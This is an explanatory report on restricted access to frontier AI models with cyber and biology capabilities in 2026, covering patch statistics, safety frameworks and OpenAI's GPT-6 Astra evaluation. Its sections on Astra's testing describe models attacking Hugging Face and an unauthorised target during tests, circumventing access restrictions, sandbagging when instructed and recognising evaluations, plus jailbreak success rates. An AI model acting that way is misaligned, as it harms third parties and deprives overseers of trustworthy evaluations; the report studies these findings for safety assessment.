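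| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Reported but unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,587, counting only candidates the model rated high or critical | 1,596 | 97 | 94% |
| September, ledger only | 26,153 | no count | 2,298 | 202 | 91% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 | 88% |

The share of reported flaws that were unpatched fell, but their number nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

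Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication. Anthropic could also miss patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Finally, its reports were adding work to an already overloaded security system, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first explanation no longer accounts for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches known by 2 November had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those early reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic also said that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but an average taken in May could include only flaws already patched, which were likely easier or more urgent to fix.

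Not every unpatched report describes a dangerous flaw. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so they may include false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers will probably never fix it because attackers can't normally reach it.

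Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude also tended to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Of five flaws reported in curl, a program for transferring data, one was a real security flaw, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. Five reports is a tiny sample, but the difference in severity ratings suggests that Anthropic's headline totals of severe flaws are too high unless people have checked them.

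Garrity also found that Anthropic's records did not match. In September, its dashboard reported 421 patches, while the ledger showed 202. Late entries may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but anyone could check this discrepancy.

The lowest published estimate of the share of flaws patched is misleading. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that less than 1% of the flaws the project had found by May had been patched. It divided the 97 open-source patches by the 10,000 flaws that partners found, mostly in their own software. Nobody has published a patch rate for the flaws the partners found.

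### One model in two versions

Project Glasswing left the public without Anthropic's best model, even for work unrelated to security. Anthropic responded by offering one model in two versions. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. If a Fable user asks about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

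Anthropic released the public version only a week after writing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's launch filters gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This was acceptable because vetted users who needed the blocked abilities could use Mythos. US export controls soon led Anthropic to withdraw both models for a time, but it has kept the paired design for later versions.

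Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are also one underlying model. Their scores differ only where Fable's safeguards take effect. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards barely lowered Fable's score. Anthropic's main cybersecurity comparisons include only Mythos, so they can't be used to estimate how much the safeguards reduce Fable's ability in that area.

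This design gives the whole public access to the powerful model behind a filter. If someone finds a reliable way around the filter, they get abilities that only vetted organisations had before. A limited preview avoids that weakness, but it keeps teachers, programmers and scientists from using the model for harmless work.

In August, Anthropic added an option between public and vetted access. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 would run inside security products that return only a specific result, such as a list of flaws or a suggested patch. Customers cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it much harder to steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws can still help an attacker if it describes someone else's code, so the design also relies on customers scanning only code they own.

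### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI builds separate cyber models instead of offering one model in two versions. The cyber models are not always more capable than the general ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber got extra training in finding and exploiting flaws, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, possibly because its reports were shorter. The most important difference for users is still how often the models refuse.

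OpenAI has added restrictions as its models have become more capable. In August, it split Daybreak into its two tiers, Blue and Red, days after announcing a delay to GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. By the end of November, users with Blue approval got fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Sol, but they needed Red approval to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Another cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, required separate approval in addition to Red.

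OpenAI also has a restricted model for biology, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April for qualified companies in the United States. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. A subscription alone does not give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind beat the public GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 research tasks in the LABBench2 test, so public users were not far behind on some of this work. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

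Google was the last of the three to restrict a cyber model. On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria, price or date for general release. On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and a formal programme called Fairwind with more than 650 partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, applicants undergo background checks on their security history and ethical record, and partners may not share or resell access.

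| Programme, late 2026 | What the public can use | What vetted users get | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Claude Fable 5.2, with filters on high-risk topics | Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cyber filters at each higher tier | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | General models with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on general models; separate cyber models in the Red tier | Organisations; individuals for Blue only |
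| OpenAI, biology | General models and a free research plug-in | GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations |
| Google, cybersecurity | Its code-repair agent, CodeMender, with public models, for any Google Cloud customer | CodeMender with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Governments and organisations, through Google Cloud |

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Approval for cybersecurity does not lift the biology safeguards, so a user who needs access for both kinds of work has to qualify for each separately.

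### Whether defenders gained

Large organisations with their own security staff used early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws it found in one version of the browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. These figures come from Anthropic, but some of the fixes are public. Willison traced one fix, in OpenBSD, to a March 2026 change in code that was about 27 years old.

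Open-source projects gained less because finding flaws was no longer their main problem. A report by three security bodies, which CyberScoop described in June, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest that patching is the harder part. By 22 May, companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that uses the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The flaws may not have been equally hard to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Having staff who could make repairs seems to have mattered more than having access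 to the strongest model.

Anthropic has shifted some of its support accordingly. In June it said it would steadily move from finding flaws towards getting them fixed, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone still has to decide whether each patch is safe to accept. This review seems to have remained slow, at three patches a day between May and November.

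No public evidence shows how many attacks the early access prevented. In May, Anthropic described only one specific case, in which Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A general fraud-detection system might have caught that too.

### Who was left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme then had about 200 members, at most about 0.1% of that number. Choosing members whose software had the most users was a sensible way to spread the benefit, but it left others, such as the European banks, unable to check systems they had built themselves.

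OpenAI acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves, so it planned to reach them through security contractors and government-supported programmes. This is probably more useful to a rural hospital than direct access, though the hospital would depend on a contractor that has access.

Anthropic let volunteer maintainers apply for Mythos Preview from the start through its programme for open-source projects, but independent researchers had to wait until October, when its verification programme began offering the Mythos models to individuals. By then, Anthropic was more open to individuals than OpenAI was. Approved individuals can use Anthropic's strongest model with some cyber restrictions lifted, while OpenAI reduces refusals for individuals only on older or smaller models.

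Organisations outside the United States were also at a disadvantage. Every launch partner was American, and European financial supervisors spent weeks asking for access. GPT-Rosalind was available only to US companies for almost five months. Anthropic expanded Glasswing after working with the US government, and the two now jointly review applicants for its top tier. A foreign electricity company may therefore need approval from both. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

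Security companies without early access had the most direct commercial complaint. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the beginning, and organisations without it spent two months lobbying Anthropic, as Axios reported. A security company that can't use the best model may lose customers to one that can, even if its product is otherwise better. The developer deciding who gets access also sells competing products, such as Anthropic's Claude Security.

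Later rules have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms that want to use its models for clients or build them into limited products, but it does not yet allow products in which customers can prompt the model directly. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from using it to serve customers, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a separate partner programme that lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their products.

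### Whether the danger was marketing

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he argued that the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and that the figures on patching looked odd. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust results it would not describe in detail.

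Whether the claim about other models holds depends on the date, because Mythos seems to have had a real lead but only for a short time. In April, it was far better than Anthropic's previous model at writing exploits, and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. By the time Schneier wrote, after the May update, GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos on the institute's expert-level tasks.

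Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release builds publicity, but thought the caution was justified. He cited experienced maintainers who had recently changed their minds about AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they began to identify real problems. This testimony is valuable because it is independent of Anthropic, but it concerns AI tools in general. It therefore supports the claim that software faced a new danger more strongly than the claim that Mythos in particular had to stay restricted.

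Schneier's complaint about missing detail was fair at the time. In April, VulnCheck found 40 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. In June, VulnCheck reported that Anthropic's ledger still showed just 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after it was published.

Anthropic replies that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It waits the usual 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details. In the meantime it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets others check later that Anthropic has not altered the description. By November its ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries. A hash can prove what Anthropic had written down, but not that the flaw was serious or even real, so outsiders still have to wait for the details.

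OpenAI made a different criticism in its April action plan, without naming Anthropic. It argued that limiting such systems to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because criminals already get useful help from weaker models and will not wait for defenders to catch up. OpenAI was a competitor promoting its own access programme, and it later required two approvals for access to its strongest cyber model. Its argument still has force against a long restriction, because most defenders also have to wait until it ends.

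Axios identified a commercial motive at both companies, since selective access let them sell powerful cyber models while keeping them from the public. Despite the limited access, Anthropic charges about a third as much for Mythos 5.2 as it set for Mythos Preview in April, with prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

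## The tests a model must pass before access widens

Before widening access to a frontier model, a developer tests how dangerous the model could be and whether its safeguards are strong enough. The developer's safety policy sets out which capabilities to measure, what levels of capability call for stronger safeguards, and who decides whether to widen access. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its policy's highest risk class.

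### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (how much a model speeds up AI research). It covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

For each kind of ability, OpenAI rates a model *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a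 High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

The framework turns test results into a decision in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an "indicative threshold" that staff set beforehand.
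2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper work, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a report on how severe harm could happen, which safeguard addresses each route, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

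The scores leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat:

| Subject of the test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
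| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the questions on hands-on knowledge, and a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as correct. Astra crosses two thresholds without this adjustment and three with it. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, although it thinks two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

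Astra scored below the cutoff on each of four harder tests for the Critical threshold in biology. But OpenAI calls these cutoffs preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features developers' policies shared in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had the best-known version. It matched levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

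Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The third version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model on its own only if it believes both that it is clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety work.

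The new condition may rarely apply. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were so close on the Arena ratings that none had a clear lead, though a company's unreleased models may be further ahead. Anthropic has still delayed voluntarily since the revision, postponing its main training run by at least six weeks. But it chose to do so at the time, and outsiders can no longer point to a general promise that required the delay.

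OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its September 2025 framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before public launch. In the review, staff use evidence to argue that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and added a level for "harmful manipulation". According to the definition quoted on the marketing agency Winsome Marketing's blog, this level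 covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so a very persuasive model could trigger a review at Google but not at OpenAI.

### GPT-6 Astra from first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Astra was not one of them, but the attack affected how OpenAI finished Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

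On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for its model Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

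OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The two-week pause was over by then, but many tasks involving Astra were still on hold until safer computing environments were ready, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

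OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. The run was for future versions of Astra, not the one it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, disclosed the restart, confirmed that Astra was rated Critical, and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release. The public therefore learned of the rating and the clearance together, two days before the launch.

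Access then widened quickly. On launch day, most people could not yet use GPT-6 Astra, according to Schoon (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*. The first users were enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, and Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, report the next two steps. The last date comes from OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of the company's posts, and the other September dates come from the system card.

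| Date in 2026 | Who or what was added |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Enterprise customers on the cybersecurity platform |
| 4 September | Business customers, and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month |
| 5 September | Plus subscribers paying $20 a month |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models rated High |
| 29 September | Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for security work |

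These dates mark when each step began. *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* (Parvez, 2026) was written for people who still had no access on 13 September, and the wait annoyed paying subscribers.

OpenAI can't have learned much from the first customers before it let in the next group, because the steps were a day apart. With GPT-2, it had months between steps and used them to gather research. OpenAI also staged access by ability, which was more meaningful. At launch, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to add Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted access programme, later.

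In OpenAI's tests, Blue raised Astra's completion rate on tasks that involved writing a trial exploit from 2.4% under the standard safeguards to 92%. On authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue therefore seems more useful to red teams than Astra's 3.5% score with it on OpenAI's test of the most advanced requests would suggest.

The process took 27 days from the first public warning to the first outside access. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, about OpenAI's usual gap between main models in 2026. The safety work may have delayed a launch that would otherwise have come unusually early, but it did not make the gap unusually long.

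### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must build attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

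The strongest evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's security experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Breaking into the operating system took it less than 12 hours.

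Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got less dramatic results. On its test of attacks against real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's experts had tested only two. OpenAI could also have used Irregular's results to argue against the rating. It chose the stricter reading, although this meant more work and a more restricted launch. This is evidence that developers who grade themselves don't always choose the convenient answer.

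### The evidence that the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's most quoted figure comes from a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's trained refusals. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. In the biology part of the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. The 5.8% figure doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol refused dangerous biology questions from real users. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts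 from an attacker model it had kept out of Astra's training.

Astra still gave unsafe help on 8.5% of the cyber prompts, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some methods work repeatedly and others never do, but the calculation shows why a high refusal rate alone can't stop a persistent attacker. An attacker may also split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, which a test of individual jailbreaks doesn't measure.

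The 91.5% figure understates the protection in one respect, because OpenAI tested the model without the filters, monitoring and account checks that surround it in use. Four private firms then attacked the complete system, with more information than ordinary users get about which safeguard had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required it to work across many kinds of forbidden request and leave the model's skill largely intact. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These tests of the whole system are better evidence that Astra was safe enough to release than the 91.5% figure is.

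OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. To imitate the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack, it gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles with an easier, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, seriously attacked that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In a milder test, where a warning or an access error blocked an office task, Astra still looked for a way around the restriction 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

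A model's rating determines its safeguards. OpenAI rated the two cheaper GPT-6 models High in cybersecurity, for example, and gave them the same protections as the GPT-5.6 models, without the additions it had made for Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreaks, a smaller share than Astra did. The lower rate is reasonable if GPT-6 Sol is less dangerous, so the accuracy of the capability tests matters as much as the safeguards.

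### What tests can miss

OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower limit because someone may later find better prompts or tools. The risk of underestimating a model is greater if it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing this secretly. A capability threshold does little to control access if a model can stay below it unnoticed. However, Astra underperformed only on instruction, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to.

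Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. In a simulation of ordinary coding work at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor in general, although the model behaved better than its predecessor.

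Some errors are simpler mistakes in how a test is set up. One biology test asked the model to pick out working proteins, but a setting with "single_true" in its name let early versions of the model work out how many right answers to expect. OpenAI retired the test. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, it also corrected Astra's scores on a health test that staff had configured wrongly. Neither mistake affected the cyber rating.

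Outside testers often have too little time to make up for these problems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that limited time had made its analysis of Astra less thorough, and it could not finish testing how the model behaves as an agent. Agent tests are slow because a single attempt can take hours or days. A developer that releases a main model every seven or eight weeks has to fit these tests into a small part of that period.

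Use by staff can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of employees. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

### A review at each stage

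That experience supports treating internal deployment as a release stage of its own. OpenAI did this with Astra, which had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it and then went through a period of restricted use. OpenAI extended the idea to its models in general in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it is released.

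OpenAI uses different controls at each stage. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training runs without an internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. During internal deployment, OpenAI focuses on testing the model's alignment and monitoring its behaviour. After release, it focuses on preventing misuse and harmful actions by the model at large scale.

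A review before public release would have come too late for the models that attacked Hugging Face, which had not been released. A review before staff use can catch such problems earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the document would be a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

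### Who holds the developer to its policy

OpenAI writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and makes the final decision. It is doubtful how firmly the framework binds the company. In it, OpenAI promises to halt further development of any model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards, but in April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating.

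OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having done so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, objected that the company was improvising safeguards instead of applying standards written in advance. OpenAI had said in August that it needed a broader approach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

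In OpenAI's defence, it introduced stricter rules in August and held back its largest training run while it applied them. It is hard to tell whether that satisfied the promise, because the full report on Astra's safeguards is private. But the coalition is right on the main point. A threshold works best as a check on release when the developer has written down beforehand which requirements must be met, because requirements written during a launch are easier to fit to the safeguards that happen to be ready.

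The law adds only some pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate policy for complying with Californian and European law. It applies mostly to models that outsiders can already use. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties in California for breaking this policy, but that the promise to halt appears only in the older framework.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions. The public doesn't know which models were involved or how long they were delayed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, has its own staff for this work.

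OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can make it harder for OpenAI to overlook bad results, but under the framework the company's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

Commercial pressure affects the decision to widen access even when the tests are sound. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. The company proposes common thresholds that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before building more capable models, starting with how well people can monitor a model.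 It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

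## How long a head start lasts

Early access gives defenders a head start, which lasts from when the first selected users get a capability until everyone, including attackers, can use it. How much the head start helps depends on how fast organisations repair their software and how soon attackers get a model just as good. For Claude Mythos Preview, plausible end dates for the head start range from 16 to 211 days after the announcement.

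### The condition for full success

Early access succeeds fully if defenders finish repairing the flaws a model can find before attackers can find them with a similar model. Counting in days from the first selected users' access, that means

F + R + I ≤ min(L, W, C, O)

The left side is the time defenders need:

- F is the time to find a flaw.
- R is the time to write, test and publish a repair.
- I is the time to install the repair on every affected system.

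The right side is the length of the head start. It takes the smallest of four numbers, because an attacker needs only one source:

- L is the day the model leaks or a thief steals it.
- W is the day its developer releases the capability widely.
- C is the day a competitor releases a model with the same capability.
- O is the day somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent.

On 26 June 2026, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write attacks. Suppose that this ended the head start and that, as an illustration, defenders take 10 days to find a flaw, 30 to fix it and 60 to install the fix. They would need 100 days but have only 80, so the systems slowest to install the fix would be exposed for 20 days.

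The condition is very strict because it must hold for every flaw and every system. In its April action plan, OpenAI listed ageing and end-of-life systems among the weaknesses that attackers already exploit. If a manufacturer no longer issues updates for a machine, I is infinite and no head start is long enough. A more useful measure is how much exposure a head start removes.

### Measured repair times

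Anthropic reported that, in a project with Mozilla before Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Maintainers also took an average of two weeks to patch severe flaws, according to an early Anthropic figure that counts only flaws already patched. The median time to install a patch fully is 43 days, according to Verizon. The last column below uses the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, most of which had no known patch 164 days later.

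| Step | Illustrative | Quickly fixed flaw | Most early open-source reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Fixing | 30 days | 14 days | more than 164 days |
| Installing | 60 days | 43 days | 43 days |
| Total | 100 days | 71 days | more than 221 days |

At the median installation time, the patch for a quickly fixed flaw is installed nine days before an 80-day deadline, but half of all installations take longer. For the slow open-source flaws, the deadline passes before a patch is available. The totals also combine figures from different groups of flaws. Nobody seems to have published installation times for the fixes from Project Glasswing.

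Mozilla, a well-staffed organisation, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 with access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so its fixes are installed faster than those for a hospital's or factory's software. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made finding and fixing flaws so fast that the hard part left is installing the fixes.

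### Why a short head start still helps

In the illustrative example, the fix is ready on day 40 and the last system installs it on day 100. Suppose that systems install it at an even rate between those dates, and that attackers can hit any unpatched system from the day they get the capability. The average time that a system is exposed then depends on the head start as follows:

| Head start | Average exposure per system |
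|---|---|
| None | 70 days |
| 14 days | 56 days |
| 40 days | 30 days |
| 80 days | about 3 days |
| 100 days | none |

With an 80-day head start, two thirds of systems are safe when attackers get the capability, and the rest are exposed for 10 days on average. The head start falls 20 days short of the condition but still removes about 95% of the exposure. The early days help most because each one shortens exposure for every system, while the last days help only the slowest systems to be secured. Those systems may matter disproportionately if they include hospitals or water utilities.

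The calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves. But they can also compare a program before and after a patch, see what changed, and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. It was also given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and built 8 attacks that took full control of the machine.

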